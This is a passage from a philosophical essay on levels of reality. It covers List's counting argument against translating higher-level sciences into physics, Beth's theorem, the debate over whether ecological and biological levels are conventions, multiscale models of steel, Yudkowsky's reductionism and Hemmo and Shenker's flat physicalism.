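List denies that supervenience implies reduction. Translating "inflation is rising" into physics requires a physical sentence that is true in exactly those physical worlds where inflation is rising. List argues that usually no such sentence exists, on two assumptions. The first is that there are infinitely many possible physical worlds, since the universe could have started in infinitely many ways. The second is that the language of physics is countable, as English and all the familiar formal languages are. This means that someone could number its sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ended.

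An infinite collection of worlds has too many subsets for anyone to number them like this. Suppose that S₁, S₂, S₃, … is meant to be a complete list of the sets of worlds. Choose an endless sequence of different worlds w₁, w₂, w₃, … and form a new set D from them by the rule

wₙ ∈ D if and only if wₙ ∉ Sₙ

D differs from S₁ about w₁, from S₂ about w₂, and so on, so it isn't on the list. The sentences of physics form a list, so there are sets of worlds that no sentence of physics describes. Physics can describe only countably many of the uncountably many sets. List concludes that translation is "the exception rather than the rule", and wrote in 2019 that it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if the special sciences lined up with physics so well.

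Fodor allowed that some physical predicate covers all monetary exchanges. List's argument goes further, since it suggests that there may be no finite predicate that does.

A fact about most sets is weak evidence about the sets that scientists use. Almost all real numbers lack a finite definition in any given countable language, but √2 and π have short ones in ordinary mathematics. Economists have a countable language too, so only countably many sets need a translation, and physics has enough sentences to supply one for each. A physical definition of the set of worlds with rising inflation could fairly be called a "cosmic coincidence" if someone had picked that set at random from all the sets there are. But people formed the concept of inflation by observing and measuring things, so the set is far from a random choice. The temperature of a gas, another measured quantity, has a short molecular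 description. List grants that two levels could correspond completely, and the counting argument gives no estimate of how often they do.

Dewar and colleagues show without counting that supervenience can occur without translation. Their counterexample can be pictured as an endless row of lamps. The lower-level language has a basic sentence for each lamp, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, which is true when that lamp is on. The higher-level language has one basic sentence, F, which is true only if all the lamps are on. The state of the lamps determines whether F is true. But any lower-level sentence is finite and so mentions only some of the lamps. Its truth value is the same whether every lamp is on or only an unmentioned lamp is off. F is true in the first case and false in the second, so no lower-level sentence translates it.

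This settles the logical question in List's favour, but the obstacle is easy to remove. The lower-level language could express that every lamp is on if it had the word "every", or if it allowed infinitely long sentences such as "P₀ and P₁ and P₂ …". Jeremy Butterfield makes the general point in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) that supervenience amounts to definability with infinitely long definitions allowed. Failures of translation like this one come from the limits of finite languages, so they are not evidence that higher-level facts involve anything beyond the lower-level facts that determine them.

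The gap between supervenience and reduction still matters to philosophers who agree with Fodor that everything is physical but psychology is irreducible. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience without Reducibility*, points out that the standard versions of this view accept the supervenience of whole worlds but reject reduction, so they would be inconsistent if that supervenience implied reduction.

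### When translation does follow

Dewar and colleagues also prove that supervenience does imply translation under two conditions. The proof covers first-order languages, which can express "all" and "some" as well as "and" and "not". One condition is compatibility, which means that the two languages must agree about any vocabulary they share. If they share vocabulary, the higher-level objects must already be among the things that the lower-level language describes. A physics that described only particles, and nothing made of particles, might therefore fail this condition.

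The other condition, characterisability, requires a theory T, in the combined vocabulary of both levels, that is true of all possible combinations of lower-level and higher-level facts and of no others. For psychology and physics, T would be a psychophysical theory. T may contain infinitely many sentences, but each must be finite.

Given supervenience, any two worlds that satisfy T and agree on all the lower-level facts also agree on the higher-level ones. Logicians then say that T implicitly defines the higher-level terms. According to Beth's theorem, any term that a first-order theory defines implicitly also has an explicit definition in that theory. So for each higher-level term, there is a finite lower-level formula that T proves equivalent to it. Replacing each term with its formula translates every higher-level sentence into lower-level terms.

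This theorem doesn't apply to the lamps because they have no such T. A theory could include "if F, then P₀", "if F, then P₁" and so on for every lamp. But it would also need to express that F is true if all the lamps are on, which no set of finite sentences in that language can do.

List replies that assuming characterisability comes close to assuming bridge laws, so it is unsurprising that translation follows. Dewar and colleagues agree that the assumption is fairly strong, but point out that a joint theory T need not be stated as a set of bridge laws. List's complaint has some force, since Beth's theorem guarantees that T contains the bridge laws implicitly. But List doubts that psychology and physics have such a theory because we often can't spell out the bridge laws between levels, and this is mostly evidence about what scientists have managed so far. A suitable T could exist without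 anyone knowing it, so neither result settles whether psychology is translatable into physics in principle.

### The argument from scientific success

For the step from description to reality, List adapts the "no miracles" argument, which goes back at least to Putnam. In its usual form, the argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories weren't at least roughly true. List's version has three premises and a conclusion:

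1. Our best explanations of the world use a system of levels of description, with different concepts for physics, biology, economics and so on.
2. This way of doing science is very successful, and perhaps indispensable.
3. It would be surprising for it to work so well if nothing in reality corresponded to those levels.
4. So its success is good evidence that reality has a corresponding system of levels.

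The first premise is less obvious than it looks. The sciences use different concepts, but Angela Potochnik, a contributor to Robertson and Wilson's collection, denies that this gives them levels. She argues that different sciences often study different causes of the same phenomenon, and that there may be no clear sense in which the facts one science cites determine the facts another cites. If so, their explanations belong side by side rather than at higher and lower levels.

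The indispensability in the second premise is partly due to human limits. List remarks that biologists would be computationally overloaded if they tried to model every particle in an organism, but a being with unlimited memory would have no such problem. List's better example is a central bank that raises interest rates. Inflation may vary systematically with the interest rate but not with any particular physical arrangement that realises that rate. A being who tracked only the particles could predict each case and still miss this regularity.

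The argument depends on its third premise to get from description to reality. The success of ecologists' population models needs an explanation, and Strevens explains it by a fact about foxes and rabbits, which is that the small details tend to cancel out. If the existence of a population level means only that there are facts about populations and that lower-level facts determine them, Strevens's explanation fits List's conclusion well, but this is a modest kind of level. The success of ecology gives little support to levels understood as layers that run through the whole of nature, because local regularities would explain that success equally well.

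List also cites Wimsatt's observation that Ockham's razor, the rule against positing more than necessary, doesn't determine how much is necessary. A world as layered as a rain forest might be the simplest one that accounts for everything. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects levels just because a world without them would be simpler, but it isn't evidence that our world has them.

### Heil's charge

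The philosopher John Heil thinks that arguments of this sort infer what the world is like from how people describe it. His *Levels of reality* (2003) blames the belief in levels of being on a tacit "Picture Theory", according to which people can make such inferences. Heil does not object to levels of description or explanation. A review of his book *From an Ontological Point of View* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his description of the resulting view as "ontologically, but not analytically, reductive". On this view, everything is physical, but talk about minds need not be translatable into talk about physics.

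Heil's main example is pain. It can be true that a person and an octopus are both in pain, but Heil denies that the predicate "is in pain" must therefore pick out a property they share. If that is right, psychology could be untranslatable even if there are no psychological properties in addition to the physical ones. List's result about translation would then not help establish a psychological level of reality. In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* (2025), Heil similarly objects that people who attribute emergent powers to wholes mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality.

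Eklund (2009), in *On Some Recent Criticisms of the 'Linguistic' Approach to Ontology*, argues that Heil conflates two inferences. It is reasonable to draw conclusions about what exists from which sentences are true, but absurd to conclude that something exists just because people have a word for it. Eklund doubts that any philosopher has made the second inference. As an example of the first, if "there are statues" is true, then there are statues, even if an arrangement of particles makes the sentence true.

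By this standard, Heil's charge would be fair against anyone who took List's construction of worlds from sentences, by itself, as evidence of levels. It is less effective against the no-miracles argument, on which the success of the sciences is a reason to think their sentences are at least roughly true.

However, the truth of those sentences gives List a stronger argument for the reality of cells and prices than for the reality of levels. If "this cell is dividing" is true, then there is a cell. It doesn't follow that there is a cellular level, because the sentence doesn't mention one. As Eklund notes, someone can also deny that every kind of word corresponds to something in the world. "Or" occurs in many true sentences, but we need not think that it corresponds to anything. Likewise, the way scientists sort their sentences into separate languages could reflect something about scientists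 rather than about the world they describe.

List can answer that a biological level is just the totality of biological facts. That makes the inference much safer but leaves less for Heil to reject. They would still disagree about whether pain is a property in its own right, and the no-miracles argument doesn't settle that, since Heil agrees that people are sometimes in pain.

### Levels that come too cheaply

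Robertson and Wilson's objection that levels of description are easy to produce applies directly to List's partitions, because any choice of what to leave out produces one, however arbitrary. List notes that David Lewis had already used partitions to represent what he called subject matters. One of Lewis's examples was the seventeenth century. Two worlds are alike in this respect if their seventeenth centuries are exact duplicates, or if neither has one. A complete description of a world's history determines what happened in its seventeenth century, but not the reverse, so by List's definition the seventeenth century is a higher level than the whole of history. It can have its own language and its own set of worlds, but nobody would call it a layer of reality.

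The no-miracles argument applies only to the levels that science supports in its best explanations, so it does provide a filter. Robertson and Wilson accept that levels of description can be part of a substantive theory like List's, if the theory also has some further ingredient. But usefulness alone is too weak a filter. Temperatures in whole degrees are good enough for most weather forecasts, but Knox's novelty requirement would exclude them and keep the lobster's two patterns of activity. Under List's definitions, both are levels in the same sense, so the distinction has to come from a theory of explanation.

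A conventionalist could accept List's whole formal framework, because its results hold whether people choose the partitions and languages for convenience or the partitions and languages match divisions in nature. The framework is more useful for correcting particular mistakes, such as assuming that all levels must form a single linear order or that facts which depend on physics must be expressible in the language of physics. Robertson and Wilson report that several of their contributors, including Knox and Harold Kincaid, accept the inference from levels in scientific practice to levels in reality only with restrictions.

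## The view that levels are a convention imposed on nature

Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, argue that nature is not divided into layers like those in ecology textbooks, which often start by grouping organisms into populations, populations into communities and communities into ecosystems. The philosophers Alexander Rueger and Patrick McGivern had asked whether all hierarchies are "merely different modes of representing an un-layered reality", and Potochnik and McGill suggest that they are.

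### Parts without layers

Potochnik and McGill grant that every whole has smaller parts, but they object that levels also require uniformity. There is a level of organisms only if organisms in general consist of things from the next level down, and they argue that organisms lack this uniformity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a blue whale and a yeast cell, which are both organisms. The whale's parts include organs, tissues and cells. The yeast's parts include a membrane, a nucleus and mitochondria, which in the whale are parts of its cells. So the level below "organism" contains hearts in one case and mitochondria in the other. The whale also carries gut bacteria, each of which is both a part of the whale and an organism itself.

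Oppenheim and Putnam could partly avoid this, because their level for organisms covers only multicellular ones, so yeast and gut bacteria go on the level for cells. But this puts some organisms on a different level from others, although biologists generalise about reproduction and natural selection across both. It also doesn't help with blood, since much of its water is outside the cells. In 1976 the biologist Burton Guttman similarly pointed out that tissues contain large molecules that hold their cells together, and that ecosystems contain loose molecules of food waste. Miller finds such failures unsurprising, because the part-whole relation by itself gives no reason to expect all of a thing's parts to be exactly one level below it.

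Potochnik (2021), in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, argues that composition produces nests, in which parts have parts of their own, but not levels that run across different wholes. If all the parts of a whole are one level below it, an elephant's liver and the free sodium ions in its body are on the same level, and an ion may change level when it becomes part of something else. If instead wholes on one level must have the same kinds of parts, organs are no longer a level, because many multicellular organisms have no organs and the next level below multicellular organisms would have to be cells.

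Properties don't fit neatly into levels either. Some fish hide from predators by looking like fallen leaves on a stream bed. Whether such a fish is camouflaged depends on its pigment cells, shape and posture, but also on the leaf litter around it and on whether its predators hunt underwater, by sight and in daylight. So some of the facts that determine the camouflage aren't about the fish's parts. This is a problem for anyone who expects the properties of a thing to depend on the level just below it, but not for List, whose levels consist of facts about whole worlds, including streams and predators.

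Potochnik and McGill also reject the common beliefs that higher levels are more complex and change more slowly. They cite Strevens's work on ecosystems as an example of large systems that behave more simply than their parts. An ecosystem can also collapse suddenly, while a new complex of genes can take thousands of generations to evolve. Causes can also act across levels. For example, one animal can affect another through a pheromone, which is a molecule, or by eating it whole.

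### Whether levels are natural kinds

Potochnik and McGill do not frame their case in terms of natural kinds, but it suggests an argument that levels are not natural kinds. Reconstructed, it goes as follows:

1. A natural kind supports inferences about its members that go beyond the criterion used to group them.
2. Size, composition, rate and scientific discipline sort the same things differently.
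3. No one of these criteria is the right one apart from some question that an investigator is asking.
4. So any ladder of levels is one that people have chosen.

The requirement about inference is reasonable, but it is easy to misapply. If we know that something is a cell, we can infer that it has a membrane and came from another cell, but we infer this from its being a cell, not from its being at the cellular level. A level would have to support inferences about everything on it. A whale and a yeast cell both metabolise and come from living ancestors, but so do the cells in the whale's liver, which are supposed to be on a lower level, so knowing that something is at the level of organisms adds little to knowing that it is alive.

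Size is a better basis for inference. Potochnik and McGill report that organisms tend to compete with others of similar size, eat organisms about ten times smaller, and catch infections from organisms a hundred to a thousand times smaller. But these inferences depend on the ratio between two sizes, so an ecologist can make them without dividing the scale into levels.

The criteria for levels disagree in many cases. A squirrel and an oak are both individual organisms, but the oak is about a hundred times taller. Potochnik points out that soldered joints in old water pipes deform very slowly, but many such joints can make the whole water system fail suddenly, so the larger thing changes faster. The disagreement is probably less severe for very small things. The philosopher Thomas Reydon suggested to Potochnik that size and composition correspond more closely among subatomic particles. This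 fits Wimsatt's view that several independent criteria pick out the same levels most clearly at the smallest scales.

Criteria can disagree without any of them being conventional. Counting protons groups carbon-14 with carbon-12, while counting protons and neutrons together groups it with nitrogen-14. Both groupings reflect the structure of atoms, and each supports its own inferences. Dupré's promiscuous realism allows for this. So the second premise rules out a single ladder only when combined with the third premise, that no criterion has a better claim than the others.

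Potochnik and McGill's best evidence for the third premise is the relationship between squirrels and oaks. In some years oaks produce all their acorns in one large burst, a pattern called masting. A single squirrel eats too few acorns to influence the evolution of masting, so the right comparison is between one tree and a population of squirrels. The time between bursts has evolved to be about two years, roughly a squirrel generation. But the difference in size between the two species hardly matters to how fast they will move north as the climate warms, because they spread over similar distances and the oaks depend heavily on squirrels to carry their acorns.

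An investigator can choose to ask how many acorns a squirrel eats, but can't choose the answer. Potochnik and McGill agree that differences in scale don't depend on our interests, and say that interests matter only when someone decides where to put boundaries. Sometimes the boundaries also depend partly on nature. In one study they cite, two species of birds compete for nest sites, so within an area of about ten metres one is rarer where the other is common. Over about ten kilometres they are common in the same places, because both prefer conifer forests. The relation between the two populations reverses somewhere in between, and ecologists have to discover where. Potochnik and McGill use the term "quasi-levels" for ranges of scale that different causes dominate. These are local to a subject, since the relation between another pair of birds might reverse at a different distance, but they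 aren't arbitrary.

A boundary can also be blurred without being a convention. There is no exact instant at which a dividing cell becomes two, but the existence of two cells an hour later isn't a matter of convention. A better sign of convention is that nothing else changes at the boundary, as with the class of things that weigh more than 50 kg. Some proposed boundaries between levels are like that, and others, such as the reversal in the birds, are not.

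A realist might still look for one criterion for ordering levels that matters more than the rest. Simon emphasised evolution, in which single cells came before many-celled organisms. Potochnik replies that this ordering puts bacteria alongside the organelles of more complex cells and gives no separate place to tissues or organs, though developmental biologists need one. The evolutionary and developmental orderings are each useful for their own subject, but neither seems to order nature as a whole.

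The argument is strong against a universal hierarchy of levels but much weaker against local levels. Potochnik accepts that parts of the world may turn out to be organised into levels, and asks scientists to investigate each case rather than assume this. The broader charge is that people mistake "structure we're imposing on the world" for structure they have found there. This seems right about the textbook pictures, but the argument doesn't establish it for every division that scientists call a level.

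### What could replace levels

Eronen would replace levels with composition and scale, and keep the two separate because they usually don't correspond. An oxygen molecule can be a direct component of things of very different sizes, such as a steelmaking furnace, the Earth's atmosphere or the mechanism by which cells respire. Eronen also thinks that separating the two loses nothing when scientists compare fields, since they can say that psychologists mostly study larger things and slower processes than neurobiologists do.

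How often neuroscientists use the phrase "cellular level" is a good test of this proposal. Eronen searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* and found the phrase in 572 of roughly 16,500 articles, or less than 3.5%. "Molecular level" appeared in 269 and "behavioral level" in 212. Neuroscientists can evidently report most of their results without these words. It is harder to tell from the counts whether they still rely on the idea of levels, for example when deciding which results to compare.

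Scale is an imperfect substitute for the phrase "cellular level". According to the encyclopedia, cells come in so many sizes that no range of sizes can replace the phrase. A typical bacterium is about a thousandth of a millimetre long, while some human nerve cells are about a metre long. Composition doesn't work by itself either, because a heart cell is part of a larger organism and a yeast cell is not. The easiest restatement is just to mention cells, so that "the drug acts at the cellular level" becomes "the drug changes what cells do". This leaves out the suggestion that cells form a layer between other layers, as a sceptic would want.

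Eronen doesn't propose banning the word "level". A neuroscience textbook by Eric Kandel and colleagues has a section called "Nerve Cells Differ Most at the Molecular Level", which Eronen takes to be about molecular-scale differences between cells throughout the nervous system. This reading works because the section is about molecules and doesn't depend on their forming a layer.

James DiFrisco, a philosopher of biology, would order biological processes by their rates. Molecules bind to receptors faster than neurons signal to one another, which in turn happens faster than animals reproduce. Processes that run at very different rates interfere with each other less, like the rooms in Simon's building, and this helps keep an organism stable. But the scheme covers only the processes that keep an organism's internal conditions steady, and DiFrisco says that a rate is meaningful only in comparison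 with others in the same interacting system. Potochnik therefore thinks that this scheme too produces nests. It also wouldn't recover a cellular level, because fast and slow processes occur in the same cell.

Potochnik's chapter *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels* (2024), in Robertson and Wilson's collection, uses research on aggression to illustrate the claim that different sciences often study different causes of one phenomenon. Geneticists look for genes that make aggression more likely, neuroscientists for neural pathways, and sociologists for influences in a person's surroundings. These explanations don't form a hierarchy of levels, because genes affect neural pathways but don't compose them, and a person's surroundings aren't made of that person's neurons. Potochnik suggests thinking in terms of networks instead, which would lead scientists to expect causes that are large or far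 away.

The chapter also criticizes philosophers for choosing examples that stack, such as Fodor's contrast between economics and the physics of wampum, and points out that no scientist studies the physics of wampum exchanges. That criticism is fair for wampum, but Craver's account of how a rat learns a maze draws on actual neuroscience, and each explanation in it concerns the working parts of what the previous one described. Only some explanations stack, and talking about networks doesn't settle which ones, because a network can contain clusters that themselves contain smaller clusters, and a realist like Simon would call those levels.

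### Steel rails

Robert Batterman, Julia Bursten and Mark Wilson start from how engineers and physicists model materials. Many successful models combine descriptions at several scales because what happens at one scale depends on what happens at the others. If that is common, it is wrong to picture science as a series of separate levels, each of which reduces to the one below. Franklin (2021), in *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument*, calls this the multiscale argument.

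A steel rail is one of the main examples. The simplest model treats steel as a regular lattice of atoms and predicts a rail's behaviour by scaling up from a small piece of it. This makes steel look far more brittle than it is, because steel contains dislocations, irregularities in the lattice that can move through the metal. When something strikes the rail, the dislocations move and absorb energy that would otherwise strain the bonds between atoms. Steel can also contain cementite, a hard compound that blocks dislocations, and it may be brittle where they are stuck. Engineers therefore need to know about structures much larger than atoms and much smaller than rails.

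Batterman and Bursten conclude that reductionism fails. In a study of how tiny cracks spread, Bursten adds that a quantum-mechanical model of the atoms can't represent some of the important phenomena, such as pressure waves. Franklin agrees that nobody should model a rail by starting with atoms and scaling up, but distinguishes this claim about method from a claim about the world, which is that facts about small things can explain why the larger-scale models work.

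Franklin's chapter in Robertson and Wilson's collection defends the claim about the world by explaining dislocations from below. Moving atoms out of their places in the lattice costs energy, which tends to make a dislocation narrower. Straining the crystal on either side of it also costs energy, and this tends to make it wider. The dislocation settles at the width where the total is lowest. On a standard model, the stress needed to move it is

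σₚ = [2μ / (1 − ν)] × exp[−2πd / ((1 − ν)b)]

Here μ and ν are measures of the material's elasticity, d is the distance between the layers of atoms that slide past each other, and b is how far the dislocation shifts the lattice. If ν is 0.3, a typical value for a metal, reducing d/b from 1 to ½ makes the required stress about 90 times larger. Metals bend because their d/b is high, which lets dislocations move easily. Ceramics have a low d/b and break before their dislocations can move.

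The formula leaves out nearly everything about the individual atoms, so engineers can treat dislocations as things in their own right. Franklin argues that the lattice itself explains why they can. This argument is a good reply to the claim that explanation from below is impossible. It is less complete as a reduction of steel, since Franklin acknowledges that some of the numbers in the model may come from experiments or from models at other scales, and that the explanation doesn't extend up to the scale of the rail.

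Both sides reject the traditional hierarchy. Franklin, who sees no need for levels in reductive explanation, thinks multiscale models leave us either to accept many more levels than people usually do or to stop talking about levels. But the steel example gives little support to conventionalism. Metallurgists found dislocations by trying to understand why steel is tougher than the simple model predicts, and a rail would contain them whether or not anyone modelled it. One question that *Beyond Reduction and Emergence* lists for future research is what the success of multiscale models reveals about the structure of reality.

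### Levels as fallible tools

Some defenders of levels give up on a strict definition. Daniel Brooks and Eronen, who elsewhere proposes doing without levels, argued in 2018 that levels are a heuristic, a rule of thumb that helps scientists organise a problem but sometimes fails. Scientists can use levels to divide a system into parts and then relate the parts back to the whole. They can also move to a different level when research is stuck, as when systems biologists turned from single molecules to the systems that contain them. Eronen later added to the heuristic the expectation that similar things have similar parts. For example, proteins and genes are both long chains of small units, which are amino acids in proteins and nucleotides in genes.

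On this view, the whale and the yeast are exceptions to a useful rule. Scientists tolerate exceptions to other concepts too. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or whatever inherited factor is responsible for a trait, and biologists use it productively in both senses.

Potochnik answers that the word "gene" has been central to many successful projects, but that the idea of levels contributes little to Brooks and Eronen's examples. One can take a system apart or study it whole without supposing that the parts form one level and the whole is on a higher one. Potochnik also worries that people take the heuristic too literally, that it may mislead them about most of the world, and that it discourages the search for better heuristics. As an alternative, Potochnik imagines a biology textbook arranged by the scales of space and time at which different causes dominate.

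The objection that levels contribute nothing is the strongest of these, because it applies even where levels cause no confusion. But it may hold heuristics to too high a standard, since a heuristic can be useful by reminding people to do something they could have done without it. To find out whether levels influence scientists' habits in this way, one would have to compare research done with and without them, and neither side offers such a comparison.

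The encyclopedia also reports the complaint that sceptics attack a doctrine few scientists hold. Potochnik takes the idea of levels to involve universal composition, uniform relations and completely separate layers. But biologists who write about levels often mention exceptions, and few philosophers still defend Oppenheim and Putnam's ladder. Sceptics also tend to state their conclusions in sweeping terms. Guttman called the concept "useless and even misleading" in any but its vaguest form, and the philosopher Miriam Thalos wrote that levels provide "no useful philosophical ideas whatsoever".

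Thalos rejects levels on the grounds that anyone who believes in them is committed to a "master ontology" in which everything higher derives from physics. This is hard to reconcile with how others have used levels. The organicist biologists used them to resist the view that an organism is nothing more than its chemistry, and Craver uses them without ranking the sciences.

Potochnik and McGill have better evidence that scientists hold the view they criticize. They quote an ecologist who described the nested levels of life as a hierarchy that biologists have widely adopted. They also recall that after McGill presented research on large-scale patterns in ecology, a prominent ecologist objected that work not based on population processes "is not science". This is only one remark at a seminar, but it is an example of someone using a level to decide what counts as good research. Brooks compares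 levels, as textbooks present them, to doctrines such as cell theory. If students learn about levels as a doctrine, it is fair to ask whether that doctrine is true.

Alan Love, a philosopher of biology, defends a more modest realism about levels in particular subjects. One example is protein structure, which has four levels, from the sequence of amino acids in a chain to the way several folded chains fit together. Potochnik allows that levels may work here, because proteins are uniform enough for scientists to match the levels of one with those of another.

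Love also appeals to experiments in which biologists separate a tissue into cells, which can then regroup without anyone arranging them one by one. A suitable treatment breaks the tissue into whole cells, even if the biologist would have preferred to divide it differently. This is hard to explain if the division between cells and tissue is only a way of describing things. A conventionalist could point out that a harsher treatment would break up the cells too, so the biologist still chooses where to stop. But the choice is among a few stable stopping points, as it was for Simon's watchmaker Hora. The experiments give no reason to think that liver cells and leaf cells belong to one layer of nature, and Love's modest realism doesn't require it.

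## The view that only the physical level exists

Some writers hold that the world has exactly one level, the one fundamental physics describes, and that all other levels belong to our models of it. This claim is stronger than Potochnik and Eronen's doubt that nature comes in layers, which doesn't imply that a squirrel is less basic than an electron. It is also stronger than Fazekas's account of flat mechanisms, in which neurons and receptors act on a single plane that need not be that of physics.

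### Maps of an aeroplane

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Reductionism*, describes a man who said he had been a naval gunner and insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, because Newtonian mechanics governs objects moving at such speeds. Yudkowsky replied that relativity always gives the more accurate answer, even if it takes longer to compute. For a shell moving at 1,000 metres a second, the relativistic corrections are of the order of v²/c², or about one part in a hundred billion.

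The gunner had mistaken a fact about models for a fact about shells, and Yudkowsky thinks that people who believe in levels do the same. A computer model of a Boeing 747's aerodynamics may contain nothing that represents a quark, and physicists use different models for collisions between gold nuclei. Yet the plane and the nuclei obey the same fundamental laws. All the world's computers together could not store a model of the plane's elementary fields, but Yudkowsky argues that such a model would predict the flight better than the aerodynamic model does, without any element that represents a wing. He concludes that our models of reality have many levels, but reality itself has only one. An engineer thinks about wings and lift as separate things, but the laws of physics contain no "distinct additional causal entities" that correspond to them.

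Nobody has run such a model, so the claim about its accuracy is an extrapolation from the success of physics with simpler systems. Yudkowsky qualifies the claim with "as far as we can tell". A clear counterexample would be a wing whose particles moved in ways that broke the general laws just because they were in a wing.

### Why the wing is still there

Yudkowsky accepts that planes have wings. In a follow-up essay, *Reductive Reference*, he says that the wing exists explicitly in the engineer's model and implicitly in the physics of the plane, meaning that someone who knew the complete physical state could work out where the wings were. "Implicit existence is not the same as nonexistence," he writes, and a plane without wings would fall.

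He compares a word like "snow" to a promissory note. People can recognize snow without knowing which physical configurations count as snow, and they trust that a fairly simple boundary separates those configurations from the rest. They may get a few cases wrong, such as plastic snow, and better science would lead them to redraw the boundary. Snowflakes would still count as snowflakes if physicists discovered that quarks have parts.

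Another of his essays, *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, answers a complaint by the poet John Keats, who wrote in 1819 that philosophy would empty the mine of gnomes and "unweave a rainbow". Yudkowsky replies that the rainbow is still there. His test is whether the correct explanation of a belief includes the thing believed in. If someone believes they are wearing socks because light from their socks reached their eyes, the explanation includes the socks. If they believe there is a lake in the desert because they saw a mirage, the explanation does not include a lake. By this test, scientists explained the rainbow but explained away the gnomes. Yudkowsky uses the same distinction to answer the objection that reductionists have no reason to trust their own beliefs if those beliefs result from the motion of molecules. He argues that a belief can result from molecular motion and still be a response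 to the facts.

One can apply this test to levels themselves. Yudkowsky thinks the plane seems to have many levels because our brains must compress something far too large to model in full. On this account, wings are explained, like the rainbow, while levels are explained away, like the gnomes. But the account explains only why people need simplified models, not why the models work so well. In ecology, according to Strevens, they work because small details tend to cancel out, which is a fact about the animals. To the extent that levels consist of facts like this, Yudkowsky has not explained them away.

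### Flat physicalism

In *Flat Physicalism* (2022), the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker develop a more detailed theory of a world with one level. They start from statistical mechanics and extend its treatment of heat to every other science.

Their basic notion is the microstate, the complete physical state of a system, or of the whole world, at one moment. In classical mechanics, their example, the microstate is the exact position and velocity of every particle. An aspect of a microstate is whatever a partial description of it captures, such as the average kinetic energy of a gas. Mathematically, an aspect is a function of the microstate. Two different microstates can share an aspect, whether or not anyone measures it.

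If the microstate is complete, biologists and economists cannot add anything to it and can only describe some of its aspects. Hemmo and Shenker infer that every kind in these sciences is identical to a physical aspect. The temperature of an ideal gas in equilibrium, for example, is its average kinetic energy, rather than something that accompanies or arises from that energy. They borrow the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's point that a burglar can correlate with footprints but not with himself. In an earlier paper, *Flat Physicalism*, Shenker (2017) gives the example of a cork floating in a glass of water. "Floating cork" refers to an aspect that many different states of the world could share. This view goes beyond Fodor's claim that each individual event is physical, because it makes the types physical too.

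Every microstate has infinitely many aspects, and Hemmo and Shenker give two reasons why only a few appear in the sciences. Human senses and instruments respond to only some aspects, and only some of these change in a regular way. The higher-level sciences have the job of finding the regular ones. Physicists could not find them by calculation, because the world is too complex and because the physicists are themselves part of what they would have to predict. So the other sciences are autonomous in practice, although everything they describe is physical.

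Their laws can also look quite different from physical laws. Suppose a system has only four microstates and always goes through them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then back to 1. An instrument that distinguishes only odd from even will give strictly alternating readings. An instrument that distinguishes only "low" (1 or 2) from "high" (3 or 4) will sometimes give another low reading after a low one and sometimes a high one, so a single reading doesn't determine the next. Hemmo and Shenker use diagrams of such systems to argue that one set of physical laws can give rise to strict regularities, probabilities or apparent lawlessness, depending on which aspects someone observes. They think even minds could be lawless in this way and still be wholly physical.

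### Money and temperature

Multiple realisability is the obvious difficulty for this theory. A string of wampum and a dollar bill are both money and a chair is not, although the wampum may be physically no more like the bill than like the chair. Hemmo and Shenker answer in their preprint *Why Functionalism Is a Form of 'Token-Dualism'* that the shared aspect can lie in a larger system. A person who meets either the wampum or the bill enters a brain state of taking it to be money, and a person who meets the chair does not. "Money" is therefore an aspect of wampum-plus-person and of bill-plus-person. On this account, one kind seems to have two unlike realisers only because we leave the person out of the system.

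This creates a problem, which they acknowledge. If the wampum and the bill have nothing relevant in common, the person is not detecting anything in them, and it looks like a coincidence that both produce the same brain state. The problem seems minor for money, since people can learn separately to accept shells and paper. It would be much more serious for temperature, because heat flows from hot things to cold ones whether or not a thermometer is nearby, so gases, radiation and spins should have something in common besides their effect on an observer.

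Physicists have a definition that covers all of them:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

Here E is the system's energy and S is its entropy, which measures how many microstates are available to it at that energy. Most of those microstates will never occur, whereas Hemmo and Shenker hold that a system's properties are aspects of its actual state. But they include fixed parameters and constraints in the microstate, so they could reply that these determine S for every energy, and that T is therefore still a function of the microstate. The shared aspect is then very abstract, since it concerns how the number of possible states depends on energy, not what the system consists of.

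A further problem is that Hemmo and Shenker's definition of an aspect is too broad. If every function of the microstate counts, "is wampum or a dollar bill" is also an aspect, since a function can assign 1 to every microstate that realises either one and 0 to all others. Some philosophers welcome this. Clapp, cited by te Vrugt and colleagues, argued in 2001 that higher-level kinds can legitimately be identified with such disjunctions. Hemmo and Shenker point out that multiple realisation would be impossible by definition if any shared aspect were enough, so they consider only "relevant" aspects, which could explain why the cases belong together. But they offer no general test of relevance. Such a test would have to identify which coarse descriptions are better than others, which Wimsatt and Knox were also trying to do.

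### Whether multiple realisation implies dualism

Hemmo and Shenker's boldest claim is that anyone who accepts genuine multiple realisation is committed to dualism, even if they call themselves a physicalist. Put in terms of pain, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human and an octopus are both in pain and a third creature is not, but the three are physically as different from one another as they could be.
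2. Some fact makes it true that the octopus is in pain.
3. Given how different the three are, no physical aspect of the octopus can be that fact.
4. So the fact is non-physical, and it is present in the octopus whether or not any human is ever in pain.

Hemmo and Shenker call the conclusion token dualism, because it puts something non-physical in every individual case. They argue that one can't avoid it by saying that the octopus is in pain because its state is on a list of pain states. If the list is physical, one can add it to the microstate, and the sameness is physical after all. If the list isn't physical, token dualism follows. Nor can an observer supply the missing aspect, as observers do for money, because then nobody would be in pain until someone else measured them. They conclude that, if everything is physical, any two creatures that feel the same pain must share a physical aspect.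 They don't mean "dualism" as an insult, and they allow that it may be true.

Functionalists say that the human and the octopus share a state that is caused by injury and leads to avoidance, and that this role makes the state pain. Hemmo and Shenker reply that a role is a pattern in a sequence of microstates. If the human's and the octopus's sequences share a physical aspect, functionalism is a reductive theory. If they don't, the argument for dualism applies to sequences just as it does to states.

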